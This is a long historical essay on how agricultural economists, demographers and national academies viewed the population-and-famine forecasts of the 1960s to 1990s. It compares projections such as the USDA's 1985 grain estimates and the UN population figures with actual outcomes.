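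The weather then worsened, and in 1972 world food production fell for the first time in two decades. The drop was only 1.6 percent, but the Soviet Union bought an exceptional amount of grain abroad, and the reserves that would once have absorbed the shock had shrunk. Oil and fertilizer became much more expensive the following year, and the 1974 harvest was disappointing. In poor countries, one bad year wiped out the 5 percent gain in food output per person made between the early 1960s and 1971.

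The public mood changed with the prices. In *Fear of Trying*, a reply to revived proposals for triage, the nutrition specialist Alan Berg (1975) cites an *Economist* headline, "Don't just sit there, build an ark". The Environmental Fund, an American pressure group, declared in the *Washington Post* in October 1974 that the world had reached or nearly reached the limit of its ability to feed even its present population. Johnson wrote a year later that belief in lasting scarcity appeared often in newspapers and magazines and was, he supposed, "now the more popular view".

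Lester Brown was the best-known person in the field to change his mind. He trained in agricultural economics and in 1963, at the Department of Agriculture, wrote *Man, Land and Food*, a long-range study of food and population. By 1970 he was writing hopefully about new varieties of wheat and rice in *Seeds of Change* (reviewed in Ezekiel 1970). But in 1974 he argued that "we have entered an era" of food scarcity, as quoted in The New York Review of Books. He blamed population growth and rising incomes, because people who can afford meat use far more grain, most of it as animal feed.

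Brown is the strongest example of an agricultural economist who joined the alarmed side. He forecast chronic scarcity and high prices, which might kill many people, but he did not predict hundreds of millions of deaths within the decade. His claim was stronger than Cochrane's but weaker than the Paddocks'.

D. Gale Johnson, an agricultural economist at the University of Chicago, thought Brown had misread the evidence. Brown and Erik Eckholm had published an index of world food security, which added the grain in storage to the grain that idle American farmland could produce. The index fell from 26 percent of world consumption in 1961 to 7 percent in 1974. Over half of the recent fall came from counting the idle land as used up. But the index was calculated as if idle land would yield nearly as much as land already in use, and as if all of it would return to crops. About 62 million acres had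 been idle in 1972, yet farmers planned to sow only 26 million more acres of wheat and feed grain in 1974. Johnson concluded that much of the reserve the index showed as lost had never existed.

He also thought the record of prices supported the optimists. If the world were running out of the means to grow food, grain should have become more expensive to produce, but the real price American farmers received for it fell by nearly 40 percent between 1910–14 and 1971. He quoted his Chicago colleague Theodore Schultz, a later Nobel laureate in economics, who had argued in 1974 that investment matters more than the original quality of the soil. Japan's cropland had started out much worse than northern India's and was now much better. Schultz mentioned estimates that the Ganges plain alone could feed a billion people with enough investment. Like Clark's 47 billion, this was an estimate of what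 was possible, and the investment might never be made.

Johnson called himself "cautiously optimistic", and said he would drop the word "cautiously" if he trusted governments as much as he trusted farmers. He took population growth seriously. He calculated that if food output grew by 3 percent a year for 23 years, food per person would rise by 12 percent if population grew by 2.5 percent a year, and by 25 percent if population growth slowed to 2 percent. So he accepted the problem claim, and he expected another crisis some years later, when bad weather returned. He also expected stocks to recover soon and prices to drop if the weather was normal. The price American farmers got for wheat fell by about a third over the next two years.

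The Department's economists reached much the same conclusion at the worst point of the crisis. They had begun their study in September 1973, partly because they thought the public was hearing a confusing mass of "mostly apocalyptic" views. The Economic Research Service's *World Food Situation and Prospects to 1985* (1974) called the causes of the crisis "largely transitory". The economists agreed with their fellow agricultural economist Don Paarlberg that food production would probably keep "a half step ahead" of population for the next decade, with critical shortages at some times and places. They expected serious malnutrition to persist among the poor. They did not expect food per person to decline, but wrote that the possibility "cannot be ruled out".

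Thomas Poleman, an agricultural economist at Cornell, argued around the same time that official estimates of the number of hungry people were too high. His argument was about existing hunger and bears only indirectly on whether famine was coming. Keith Campbell, an Australian agricultural economist, replied to the "doomsday" men of 1972 to 1974 in a book, *Food for the Future* (1979), which Reason's *Food Solutions* (1980) calls "unabashedly optimistic". The crisis was over by then, so it was easier for him to be optimistic than it had been for Johnson.

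Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the same figures. The United Nations had projected that by 1985 the poor countries outside the communist bloc would need to import 85 million tons of grain in a normal year, up from 16 million around 1970. *World Food Conference* (1975) treats this as grounds for pessimism. Johnson also thought imports on that scale were very unlikely, and concluded that poor countries would have to grow more food themselves, which he believed they could do. He said the recent studies agreed completely on this point.

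### One projection checked against the harvest

The 1974 report is easy to test because it gives world totals for a specific year. The Department's economists projected 1985 grain output in four scenarios, each with different assumptions about economic growth and farming methods. The Department later put the actual harvest at about 1,650 million tons. The world's population grew from about 3.7 billion in 1970 to 4.87 billion in 1985, and dividing each year's grain output by its population gives the grain per person.

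| | World grain (million tons) | Grain per person (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 1969–71 | 1,082 | 292 |
| 1985, if output had only kept pace with population | 1,424 | 292 |
| 1985, projected with slow economic growth | 1,504 | 309 |
| 1985, projected with moderate growth | 1,550 | 318 |
| 1985, projected with fast growth | 1,621 | 333 |
| 1985, projected with much more fertilizer in poor countries | 1,646 | 338 |
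| 1985, actual | about 1,650 | about 339 |

In all four projections, food grew faster than population, and the actual harvest matched the highest. The moderate projection was about 6 percent too low. The comparison is approximate because the Department has revised its old figures over the years, but no plausible revision would vindicate the pessimists. The Environmental Fund had called the chances of increasing food per person "poor", and the famine the Paddocks predicted would have required food per person to fall.

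But the second and last rows differ by only about 14 percent. A forecaster could therefore miss the total harvest by a modest amount and still be wrong about whether food per person would rise or fall, which makes the pessimists' mistake easier to understand. The totals also don't show who ate the grain. Much of it went to livestock in rich countries, and the economists had projected that the amount per person in the poor countries would rise by only 8 kilograms, to 195, by 1985.

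One good forecast is also a short track record, and the same agency had failed in 1967 to foresee the shortages of 1972 to 1974. Its economists were better at judging how much food the world could grow over fifteen years than at predicting prices over five. But the famine forecasts of 1967 and 1968 were mainly about whether harvests could keep up with population, the question these economists answered well.

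### How far a few authors represent a field

No one seems to have polled agricultural economists in this period, so we don't know what percentage of them expected mass famine. The closest evidence is from a seminar that the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations held for 30 agricultural experts from the United States, Canada and Australia. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research's *Can the World Be Fed?* (1974) summarizes the seminar for the State Department. The participants agreed that existing knowledge was enough to produce much more food, in poor countries as well as rich ones. They estimated that production could grow by 30 to 50 percent by the early 1980s, assuming normal weather, good prices for farmers and enough fertilizer. But they expressed "much pessimism" about the poor countries, where fertilizer had become scarce and expensive. The foundations chose the participants, the summary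 doesn't give the number who held each view, and no one seems to have asked them how likely a famine was.

The published views quoted here are a poor substitute for a poll of agricultural economists. Economists who turned out to be right are more likely to still be read, and one who privately thought there was a 15 percent chance of disaster had little reason to write a book about it. Several of those quoted worked for the American government, which had grain to sell, and all of them lived in rich countries.

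The economists quoted here can still show that mass famine was not the settled view of their field. If half of all agricultural economists had expected it, the chance that eight picked at random would all reject it would be about 1 in 250. The eight quoted on the optimistic side (Abel, Cochrane, Clark, Paarlberg, Johnson, Schultz, Poleman and Campbell) were not a random sample. They were not independent either, since Johnson and Schultz were colleagues and Abel and Paarlberg both worked for the Department. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than that figure suggests. But Brown, the most prominent dissenter among the economists, also stopped short of Ehrlich's forecast, and both Abel and Schmitt described the specialists as mostly hopeful during the debate.

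These economists did not give probabilities. When the Department's economists wrote in 1974 that a decline in food per person could not be ruled out, they might have meant a chance of 2 percent or of 20. The economists rejected the doom forecast and accepted the problem claim, but they left almost no record of what they thought about the risk claim.

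## What demographers and population economists said

Demographers were the specialists on the other half of Ehrlich's argument, the number of people who would need feeding. Ehrlich claimed that population would grow fast, that this growth harmed poor countries, and that it would end in mass famine. A demographer could accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Most agreed with him about the speed of growth and thought it kept poor countries poor. They wrote much less about famine, and few said clearly whether they expected the one Ehrlich predicted.

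### How fast population would grow

The United Nations has published projections of the world's population since 1951. Its *World Population Totals for 1980* lists the middle projection from each round. The last round listed, from 2002, puts the actual population in 2000 at 6.07 billion.

| Year of projection | Projected population in 2000 (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6.28 | 3.5% too high |
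| 1963 | 6.13 | 1.0% too high |
| 1968 | 6.49 | 6.9% too high |
| 1973 | 6.25 | 3.0% too high |
| 1978 | 6.20 | 2.1% too high |

The worst of these projections dates from 1968, the year *The Population Bomb* was published. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) attributes the overestimates mainly to birth rates falling faster in several countries than earlier trends suggested. It also warns that world totals hide errors for individual countries, because overestimates for some partly cancel underestimates for others. Country projections made in 1972 for the year 2000 missed by 18 percent on average. But twenty-year projections for countries of 100 million people or more, such as India, missed by an average of only 4 percent.

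The UN's population projections were almost exactly right for the period of Ehrlich's forecast. In 1968 the UN expected 4.46 billion people in 1980, and Our World in Data gives the actual number as 4.44 billion.

Ehrlich was about right on this point too. He said the population was doubling every 37 years. At that rate, the 3.44 billion people alive in January 1968 would have become about 6.3 billion by the middle of 2000, which is 4 percent too high but closer than the UN's projection of the same year. His mistake was about food. A demographer who projected 6.5 billion people was therefore agreeing with the part of Ehrlich's argument that was about right, and the projection doesn't show whether that demographer expected famine.

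Some of the higher population forecasts came from campaigners. In March 1968 the Population Reference Bureau, a private American organization, expected at least 7 billion people by 2000, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That was at least 15 percent too high. The Bureau's founder, Guy Irving Burch, was a eugenicist who wanted to restrict immigration and was not a scientist, according to *Environmental Malthusianism and demography* (Merchant 2022), a history of the dispute between demographers and the biologists who warned of overpopulation.

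### Whether growth harmed development

Demographers and biologists meant different things by overpopulation. Ehrlich considered a country or planet overpopulated when it had too many people for its natural resources. Most demographers, Merchant explains, considered a country overpopulated when its population grew faster than its economy, and their theory included no natural limit on population.

In the 1940s, Frank Notestein, who ran Princeton's population research office, and his former colleague Kingsley Davis noticed that death rates were falling quickly in some colonies that had not industrialized. In Europe and America, birth rates had fallen as countries grew richer. Notestein and Davis feared that the colonies' populations would grow too fast for the colonies to become rich, so their birth rates would stay high.

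In 1958, Ansley Coale, also at Princeton, and Edgar Hoover, an economist at the CIA, turned this fear into a model of India's economy. In the model, the main effect is on saving. A family with many small children spends more of its income on food and clothes and saves less. The government likewise has to build schools and clinics with money that could have gone into factories or irrigation. The money left for investment then has to equip more people.

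In a simplified version of the arithmetic, a country saves 10 percent of its income and needs three rupees of new capital to produce one more rupee of output a year, so its output grows by 3.3 percent a year. If its population grows by 2.5 percent a year, income per person rises by 0.8 percent. If smaller families cut population growth to 1.5 percent and raise saving to 11 percent of income, income per person rises by 2.2 percent.

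In a thirty-year simulation, Coale and Hoover found that India's income per person would end up about 40 percent higher if the country halved its birth rate, equivalent to growing about 1.1 percentage points faster each year. For decades, campaigners and officials cited this result as proof that poor countries had to have fewer births. Coale wrote in 1967 that continued high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development.

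Merchant objects that the study's assumptions entirely determined its result. The criticism is fair, and the choice of a thirty-year period mattered a great deal. A child born in the first year of the simulation is an expense for about fifteen years and then a worker for the other fifteen, while one born in the second half is an expense throughout. Over a period that short, a model of this kind will almost always favor fewer births.

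But even the unfavorable version of Coale and Hoover's model, the best-known pessimistic model in the field, contradicted Ehrlich's picture of India. Coale and Hoover projected that income per consumer would rise by 38 percent between 1956 and 1986 if birth rates stayed the same, and by 95 percent if they fell by half. The model did not rule out a famine, since a bad harvest can kill many people in a country whose average income is rising, but it gave no reason to expect one.

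Other economists doubted that population growth did even this much harm. In 1967 Simon Kuznets, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, compared countries and found no clear association between population growth and growth in output per person. Richard Easterlin reached much the same conclusion about poor countries that year. These comparisons don't prove that rapid population growth was harmless, because better medicine and government might raise both population and income and so hide some of the damage. But if high fertility had almost completely blocked development, the damage should still have been obvious.

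Julian Simon, an economist better known for his bet with Ehrlich over metal prices, went further and argued that more people could make a country richer. He accepted that children are expensive at first, but thought that they grow up to contribute ideas and labor, and that shortages push people to invent substitutes. Coale and Hoover's model allowed for neither the ideas nor the substitutes. In Simon's simulations of a poor country, published in 1977, slow population growth did slightly better than moderate growth over the first 60 years and considerably worse after 120 years or more. This result depends on its assumptions as much as Coale and Hoover's did, and nobody can check a 120-year projection against the record. Simon was never typical of the field, although the New York Review of Books reported that Washington took his views seriously.

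*Attending to history in climate change–demography research* (Merchant and Grace, 2024) reports that research in the 1980s took a middle position, finding no automatic link between population growth and economic growth because the effect depended on a country's institutions. Later evidence therefore weakened the view, held by most demographers in 1968, that population growth was a problem. It is fair to cite this as a case of specialists being too confident about population, but they were too confident that its growth would slow the growth of incomes.

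### Whether famine was coming

Donald Bogue, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, addressed the food question most directly. In his 1967 essay *The End of the Population Explosion*, he doubted that a net worldwide food shortage would ever develop, and expected that any such shortage would be mild and short. He thought people already had the means to abolish hunger within a decade or two, and that the serious difficulty would be getting food to the regions that lacked it. But he also expected "some years of acute crisis" in India, China, Pakistan, Egypt and several other countries, and wrote that without emergency help from abroad, severe famines "quite probably will develop within local areas" of some of them.

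This is close to what the agricultural economists said, and it fits what happened. The worst famine of the early 1970s was in Bangladesh, which was still part of Pakistan when Bogue wrote.

Bogue's optimism rested mostly on birth control. He argued that new contraceptives, supportive governments and willing couples would bring birth rates down much faster than past trends implied. His main example was South Korea, which adopted family planning as national policy in 1962. In a survey three years later, 89 percent of wives and 79 percent of husbands approved of it, and 21 percent of urban couples and 14 percent of rural ones were practicing it. Bogue calculated that if the share of couples practicing it rose by only 2 percentage points a year, Korea's population growth would be near zero within 35 years. He expected growth worldwide to start slowing from about 1965 and to be at or near zero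 around 2000.

Bogue was right that the population growth rate had reached a turning point, but badly wrong about how fast it would fall. The rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). But in 2000 the population was still growing by 1.2 percent, or 77 million people, a year (United Nations, 2001). That was slightly more people than the world added each year around 1970. Bogue had ridiculed other demographers for assuming that recent trends would continue, but then relied on a recent trend himself. He also had a motive for optimism, because he believed gloomy reports were hurting the morale of family planning workers. His conclusion about food held up better than his reasons for it, since the world avoided the famines even though population growth slowed much less than he expected.

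Bogue's essay also contains the best evidence that his colleagues disagreed with him. He admitted that his view was "at variance with the established view of many population experts" and complained that demographers had "terrorized themselves, each other, and the public at large" for more than a century. Critics of the reply about specialists could reasonably quote this. But he accused his colleagues of extending past growth rates into the future, and didn't say that they expected worldwide famine. A demographer could reject Bogue's forecast of zero growth, which proved wrong, without believing Ehrlich's forecast.

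*U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a literature review, quotes the prominent demographer Nathan Keyfitz as writing that the world could have nearly 18 billion people by 2050 if current rates of increase did not abate. He added that this was well over half of what the world could ever sustain, "even at a level of chronic near-starvation for all". Such alarming projections can easily sound like forecasts of starvation, but this one depends on growth rates that did not last, is about 2050, and puts 18 billion below the maximum the world could sustain. It does not support the forecast that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s.

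Kingsley Davis was the most prominent demographer on Ehrlich's side. In the 1950s he and the conservationist Fairfield Osborn wrote articles in *The Wall Street Journal* that attributed starvation in poor countries to population growth. In 1967 he argued in *Science* that voluntary family planning would not slow growth quickly enough. He later joined the board of Zero Population Growth, a campaign group whose first president was Ehrlich, and Merchant says that no other prominent demographer did so. Davis clearly thought population growth was a grave problem, and he wanted stronger measures than most of his colleagues did. It is less clear whether he also expected famines by a particular date, since he could have joined the board because he shared the group's aims, without accepting everything in Ehrlich's book.

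Philip Hauser, another Chicago demographer, disagreed with Davis, at least about the United States. He said in 1970 that talk of the population explosion was "a smoke screen to obscure other problems that should have priority", among them slums and racism. Coale had made a similar complaint in his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America, the demographers' professional body, saying it had become "fashionable to explain almost every national failure or shortcoming by rapid population growth". He also pointed out that a country with half as many people could still poison its air and water if nobody regulated its discharges.

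Notestein was the harshest critic. At the association's 1970 meeting he argued that pollution had grown much faster than population, and he called population control "a distraction from an immediate attack on pollution". He declined to review a later book of Ehrlich's because he had been saying "such nasty things about Ehrlich" in public that his friends would not believe he could be fair. Ehrlich had told an associate in 1969 that the Population Council, which Notestein had led, "hates my guts", or at least that its leaders did.

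These quotations show that leading demographers disliked Ehrlich's campaign, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because none of them concerns whether hundreds of millions of people would starve. Coale, Hauser and Notestein were objecting to his claims about pollution, American social problems and compulsory limits on births. Their preference for voluntary family planning, which takes decades to slow growth, is also weak evidence that they expected no catastrophe soon. Compulsion would not have prevented a famine in 1975 either, since most of the people who might starve in it were already alive.

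Demographers had a reason to distrust biologists who predicted food shortages. In the 1920s the biologists Raymond Pearl and Edward East had warned that the United States was running out of room. Statisticians at an insurance company, whose methods became the basis of demography, disagreed. In 1934 the demographer Pascal Whelpton warned that slower population growth would leave America and Western Europe with too much farm produce. His warning fitted the Depression years better than the biologists' fears, since the American government was paying farmers to take land out of production, partly to keep prices from collapsing. But demographers also feared that Western populations would start to shrink, and the baby boom proved them wrong.

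Some later writers give the opposite account of the profession. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* states that most demographers accepted the Malthusian view, which stayed popular until fairly recently. The disagreement is partly about what "Malthusian" means. Merchant and Grace call the belief that population growth keeps countries poor "economic Malthusianism", and by their account most American demographers acted on it. If the Malthusian view is that food is about to run out, Merchant's archival evidence counts against the claim. Her history covers mainly American demographers, but those working elsewhere don't appear to have been more alarmed. She notes that French-speaking demographers tended to want more births, and that Spanish-speaking ones criticized the idea that overpopulation caused poverty.

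Merchant argues that demographers mostly kept their criticism inside the profession, because public alarm about population helped fund their research and won support for family planning. Newspaper readers would have had trouble learning of the criticism, and an outsider in 1970 could easily have mistaken the demographers' public silence for endorsement.

Demographers also knew less about famine than one might expect. They began to study it seriously only after the 1970s famines in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. According to Merchant and Grace, they found that failed economies and governments caused famines as well as drought, and that famines had some effect on deaths and migration but very little on births. In 1968 a demographer could say with authority how many people there would be, but an agricultural economist was better qualified to say whether they would have enough to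 eat.

### Polls of demographers

There seems to be no survey from the 1960s or 1970s that asked population researchers about famine. The nearest substitute is *What is on a Demographer's Mind?*, for which van Dalen and Henkens surveyed 970 members of the field's international association in 2009. Respondents largely agreed that aging was the most important population issue, but they were greatly divided over population policy.

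The researchers in that survey also asked how low or high a country's fertility should be before its government intervenes. The median respondent chose below 1.4 children per woman or above 3.0, according to van Dalen and Henkens (2020), in *Population policy preferences of demographers around the world*. Women in poor countries were having about six children each in the 1960s. By this standard, a typical demographer would have wanted the governments of most poor countries to act. The respondents gave their answers in 2009, long after it was clear that Ehrlich's famines had not come, so demographers can want governments to slow population growth without expecting mass starvation.

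A smaller survey of European demographers in 2020 included a question closer to Ehrlich's. According to The Overpopulation Project, a group that campaigns for smaller populations, the largest share of respondents, 33 percent, disagreed that the world's population already exceeds what the earth can support. Only 10 percent fully agreed that reducing the population is crucial to cutting emissions. *Population and Climate Change*, which reports the survey, suggests that many demographers may know no more about climate change than laypeople do. The respondents also answered after fifty years of rising harvests, so their answers can't show what demographers believed in 1968.

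### Lam's address of 2011

In 2011 David Lam, an economist and that year's president of the Population Association of America, titled his presidential address "How the World Survived the Population Bomb". University of Michigan's *World Population Day* (2011) quotes him as saying that, despite the fastest population growth on record, the world had "done remarkably well in producing enough food and reducing poverty". Coale had criticized talk of overpopulation from the same post in 1968. But Lam was judging how things had turned out, so his address is not a record of what demographers had expected.

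Lam (2011) wrote in a newspaper article that October that "we survived the population bomb through hard work and creativity" and that feeding the world would take more of both. This supports people who called population growth a serious problem in the 1960s, since avoiding famine took work such as breeding wheat and building irrigation. It does not support Ehrlich's claim that no crash program could prevent the deaths he predicted.

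The demographer Stan Becker of Johns Hopkins University disputed Lam's account, answering the title of the address with "not really". He complained in *Rapid population growth continues and food production may decline with global warming* that Lam had almost ignored other species and had given only 1.4 of his 28 pages to warnings about the future. But Becker accepted that food production had kept up with population growth over the previous fifty years.

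## What national academies and government panels said about population and food

Between 1963 and 1993, national academies and American government panels published reports and statements on population and food. None forecast mass famine. Most called population growth a problem, sometimes in very strong language. The academies' language came closest to Ehrlich's in the early 1990s, more than twenty years after his book. These documents show what a group of scientists would let their institution publish, but they are a poorer guide to what the members privately believed, because a committee has to agree on wording that everyone can sign.

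### Two reports before *The Population Bomb*

Five years before Ehrlich's book, the US National Academy of Sciences (1963), a society of eminent scientists that advises the government, published *The Growth of World Population*. The report gave the conclusions of an eight-member panel, mostly biologists and physicians. The panel included the demographer Coale but no agricultural economist. Two members worked for the Population Council, a private body that promoted family planning and helped pay for the report. Introducing the report, the Academy's president, Frederick Seitz, called uncontrolled population growth "one of the most critical issues of our time".

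The panel's most alarming line, in the chapter *World Population Problems*, is that either the world's birth rate must fall or "the death rate must go back up". The panel was making a point about arithmetic, although the line sounds like Ehrlich when read on its own. If the population kept growing by 2 percent a year, 3 billion people would become more than 150 billion within two centuries, so growth had to slow at some point. That is true whether or not a famine is coming, and the panel didn't say when the death rate would rise.

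Its members were more hopeful about the next few decades. They expected India's population to double to about 900 million in 25 or 30 years if the birth rate did not fall, and they cited agricultural experts who thought Indian farmers could double their output in 20 to 25 years. They concluded that India's economy could probably stay ahead of its population "for a generation at least". This contradicts Ehrlich's forecast for India, though the margin was thin. If farm output and population both doubled in 25 years, food per person would not rise.

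The panel thought staying barely ahead was a poor result. It repeated Coale and Hoover's estimate of the gain from halving the birth rate, and warned that economic progress would "eventually be stopped and reversed" unless birth rates fell or death rates rose. The National Academy of Sciences asked for gradual remedies: fellowships in demography, five to seven years of applied research on contraceptives, and voluntary family planning. The panel was claiming that population growth was a problem, and its warning was about the distant future.

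The report closest in tone to Ehrlich's warnings was *The World Food Problem*, published in three volumes in 1967 by the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the White House. President Johnson had asked for it in February 1966, between India's two failed harvests. In *Letter From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig (1967), listed the report's four basic conclusions. The first was that mastering the problem would require "a massive, long-range, innovative effort unprecedented in human history". The second was that food supply was critical for the immediate future, and that solving the problem after 1985 depended on starting population control programs immediately. The other two were that hungry countries could not improve their farming without developing the rest of their economies, and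 that the effort would take the whole of the American foreign aid program.

These conclusions are hard to classify, but they are best treated as a very urgent problem claim, with an implied risk that nobody quantified. Anyone who doubted that governments would make an effort unprecedented in human history could reasonably have read the first one as a forecast of disaster. But the panel was asking for exactly the kind of crash program that Ehrlich said could no longer help, and there is little point in asking for one unless it might work. The year 1985 was roughly when birth control begun in 1967 could be expected to make a large difference, since preventing a birth saves little food until the child would have grown up. It was not a predicted date for famine. Schmitt, who had read all three volumes, told a conference that they struck "a realistic middle ground".

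Two months later the Department of Agriculture published its forecast of surplus, so two parts of the government were saying opposite things that summer.

### The 1970s

The Academy returned to population in 1971 with *Rapid Population Growth: Consequences and Policy Implications*. According to the National Research Council's *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986), the American foreign aid agency supported the study and Roger Revelle chaired the committee. Revelle was an oceanographer who had become a professor of population policy at Harvard. The study focused mainly on income. In a passage the 1986 report quotes, the committee calculated that if births in the poor regions fell from roughly 40 per 1,000 people to 30, income per person would double in 18 years instead of a little over 25.

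The committee plainly claimed that rapid population growth was a problem, calling its consequences serious. But even in its unfavorable case, people in poor countries would become steadily richer, with incomes doubling in 25 years, or growing by about 2.7 percent a year. Revelle did believe in limits to growth. In 1974 he told a Harvard audience that the most critical limit in the foreseeable future would be renewable resources such as air and water (Mays, *Revelle Says World Leaders Lacking in Adequate Foresight*).

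The Commission on Population Growth and the American Future was a political body with 24 members that studied the United States. Its report, *Population and the American Future* (1972), said the commission had looked for "any convincing economic argument for continued population growth" and had not found one. This is a weak claim, because growth could bring no benefit and still do little harm. The members thought that a gradual and voluntary end to growth would help the country solve its other problems.

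The members didn't expect hunger in the next fifty years. According to Negative Population Growth's *Population and the American Predicament*, which was written to argue against complacency, they thought the worst resource problems would be regional water shortages, crowded recreational land and, because good farmland was limited, substantially higher food prices. Five members dissented on various points, according to the magazine *Resources*, but their dissents may not have been about population growth, since the recommendations included more liberal abortion laws.

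In 1977 the Academy's research arm published a long study of food and nutrition that President Ford had requested. Its steering committee looked for research that could raise harvests and improve diets, and thought that governments could end the worst of world hunger within a generation if they had the will to act. The study was one of the more hopeful problem claims.

*The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980), which the Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department wrote for President Carter, was much gloomier. Its opening sentence predicted that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be "more crowded, more polluted, less stable ecologically, and more vulnerable to disruption". This goes further than a problem claim because it forecasts decline, but it does not forecast catastrophe. The report projected that world food production would grow by 90 percent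 between 1970 and 2000, or slightly less than 15 percent per person. Most of the gain would go to people who already ate well, and parts of Africa and South Asia would gain nothing or lose ground. The report also projected that the real price of food would double, but it fell.

### From the 1971 report to the 1986 report

The Research Council's 1986 report and the Academy's earlier report agree that slower population growth would help most poor countries, but they differ a good deal on how much it would help. Critics of population alarm sometimes describe the 1986 report as a reversal of the Academy's position, which overstates the change.

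The members of the 1986 working group were all social scientists. Its chairs were D. Gale Johnson, the agricultural economist who had disputed Lester Brown's index of food security, and Ronald Lee, a demographer at Berkeley. Of the nine members, four came from economics departments and the rest from population programs at universities or the World Bank. Samuel Preston, a demographer, was mainly responsible for the first draft. Appointing Johnson may have influenced the result, but the change of disciplines can't fully explain why the 1986 report differs from the 1971 report, because the passage quoted from the 1971 report is also an economic calculation.

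The evidence had also changed. Population in the poor countries had grown faster than ever before, yet income, literacy and life expectancy had reached record levels. Life expectancy at birth in developing countries rose from 41 years in the early 1950s to almost 57 in the early 1980s. The working group also found little evidence that a country's rate of saving depended on how fast its population grew or how many children it had, a link on which Coale and Hoover's model had depended heavily. Some of the evidence was old, however, since Revelle's committee had already acknowledged that countries with faster population growth did not have slower growth in income per person. That committee had still concluded that population growth was harmful.

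The estimated economic gain from slower population growth fell by about half between 1971 and 1986. Cutting births from 40 per 1,000 to 30 slows population growth by 1 percentage point a year. The 1971 calculation assumed that a country with fewer people would produce just as much in total, so income per person would grow about 1 point faster. In 1986 the National Research Council assumed that a smaller workforce would produce less. In its simple model, slowing workforce growth by 1 point lowers output growth by half a point, so income per person grows only half a point faster. After thirty years, people would be 16 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, compared with about 35 percent under the 1971 assumption.

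The 1971 assumption is about right for the first fifteen years after births fall, because children don't work, and the later one makes more sense after that. The working group also warned that its model left out effects in both directions. Children in smaller families would probably be healthier and better educated, but a country with fewer workers might put less effort into irrigation and agricultural research.

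The group concluded that "slower population growth would be beneficial to economic development" in most developing countries, and found "little support for either the most alarmist or the most complacent views". It still considered population growth a problem, though its claim was milder than the one made in 1971. The group favored voluntary family planning and thought drastic legal limits on births were much harder to justify.

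Its account of famine differed most from Ehrlich's. The members blamed the famines in Bengal in 1942–43 and Bangladesh in 1973–74 mainly on falling purchasing power among laborers, made worse by speculators who hoarded food. They thought that rapid population growth, combined with badly functioning markets, had also contributed to the distress in Ethiopia and to the 30 million deaths of China's Great Leap Forward. But they noted that China's farm output rose by 51 percent in the five years after its 1979 agricultural reforms, and judged that limiting births had probably done much less for farmers' incomes than the reforms had.

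According to the essay *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?*, the report attracted a few scholarly reviews and was otherwise ignored. Thomas Merrick writes that the idea that lower fertility reduces poverty had gone out of fashion by the 1990s, but that newer evidence has partly revived it. He adds that the size of the benefit depends on timing and economic policy.

### The statements of 1992 and 1993

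On February 26, 1992, six years after the working group rejected the most alarmist views, the leaders of the Academy and of Britain's Royal Society issued a far more alarming document, *Population Growth, Resource Consumption, and a Sustainable World*. The news agency IPS quoted much of it in *British, U.S. Scientists Take Joint Stand* (1992). The leaders warned that if population grew as predicted and people went on behaving as they did, science and technology "may not be able to prevent" irreversible damage to the environment or continued poverty for much of the world. Unrestrained consumption, they added, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for the global environment".

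This is a risk claim, since it describes a possible catastrophe and uses "may" and "could" throughout. The feared catastrophe had also changed, as the statement was about the environment far more than food, and it blamed energy use in rich countries as well as births in poor ones. It also acknowledged that new technology, including in farming, had proved many pessimistic predictions wrong. The statement had narrower backing than its title page suggests. The Royal Society later described it as a statement by the two academies' officers, and according to the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997) the two presidents signed it, so it doesn't show what ordinary members thought.

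The next statement, signed by representatives of 58 academies, had much wider support. It came from a "Science Summit" on population, organized by 15 academies, where scientists from academies around the world met in New Delhi in October 1993. The text published by the National Academy of Sciences set a goal of zero population growth "within the lifetime of our children". Its central judgment, in the academy's words, was that "continuing population growth poses a great risk to humanity". The closing section, *Action Is Needed Now*, described humanity as "approaching a crisis point".

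Norman Myers, a member of the Royal Society's delegation, argued in *The 'Population Summit'* (1993) that the New Delhi statement fell short of the 1992 one because so many academies had to agree on it. This is debatable, because the sentence about a great risk to humanity has no "may" or "could" in it. In that respect it is the strongest thing any of these bodies wrote, though it is still a claim about risk.

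In a shorter version published by the academies' network, the IAP (1994), the signers also said that food production had fallen behind population growth over the previous decade, and that even on the most optimistic assumptions the population would peak at 7.8 billion in the middle of the 21st century. The population passed 7.8 billion around 2020, and food production had more than kept up. This is evidence that the signers were too worried about food. It is weaker evidence about their general warning, which claimed only that there was a risk and also covered greenhouse gases and the loss of species.

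The African Academy of Sciences declined to sign the summit's main statement, although it was one of the 15 organizers. Down To Earth's *Not merely a numbers game*, a report from the summit, quotes H. W. Okoth-Ogendo of the University of Nairobi, who complained that the statement set a target for population growth but none for improving people's lives. The African delegation issued its own statement, which described people as a source of development and not merely as consumers of resources. But the national academies of Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Uganda signed the main statement.

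Other academies may also have refused to sign. *The Population Summit* (1995), a review of the published proceedings, reports that more than 60 academies were represented, so a few others probably attended without signing. The list of signers includes no academy from Japan, Italy or Spain, but those academies may not have attended.

Myers explains that the organizers of the academies' meeting wanted to help the United Nations population conference in Cairo the following year by "removing scientific dissent so far as possible". The 58 signatures are therefore good evidence of what the academies were willing to say together, but weaker evidence that each academy had studied the matter and reached the same view.

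The participants did hear from experts on the subject. According to the summit program kept by the IAP, Preston, the main drafter of the 1986 report, presented the evidence on population and the environment. Keyfitz, the demographer who had calculated a population of 18 billion, argued in a paper with Kerstin Kiessling that high consumption in rich countries was a greater problem than population growth in poor ones.

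### How far the academies went

Defenders of the AI warnings can cite these documents as evidence that academies never accepted the famine forecast. None of the reports predicts that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, or gives a date for mass famine. *The World Food Problem* comes closest, but it still treats the problem as solvable.

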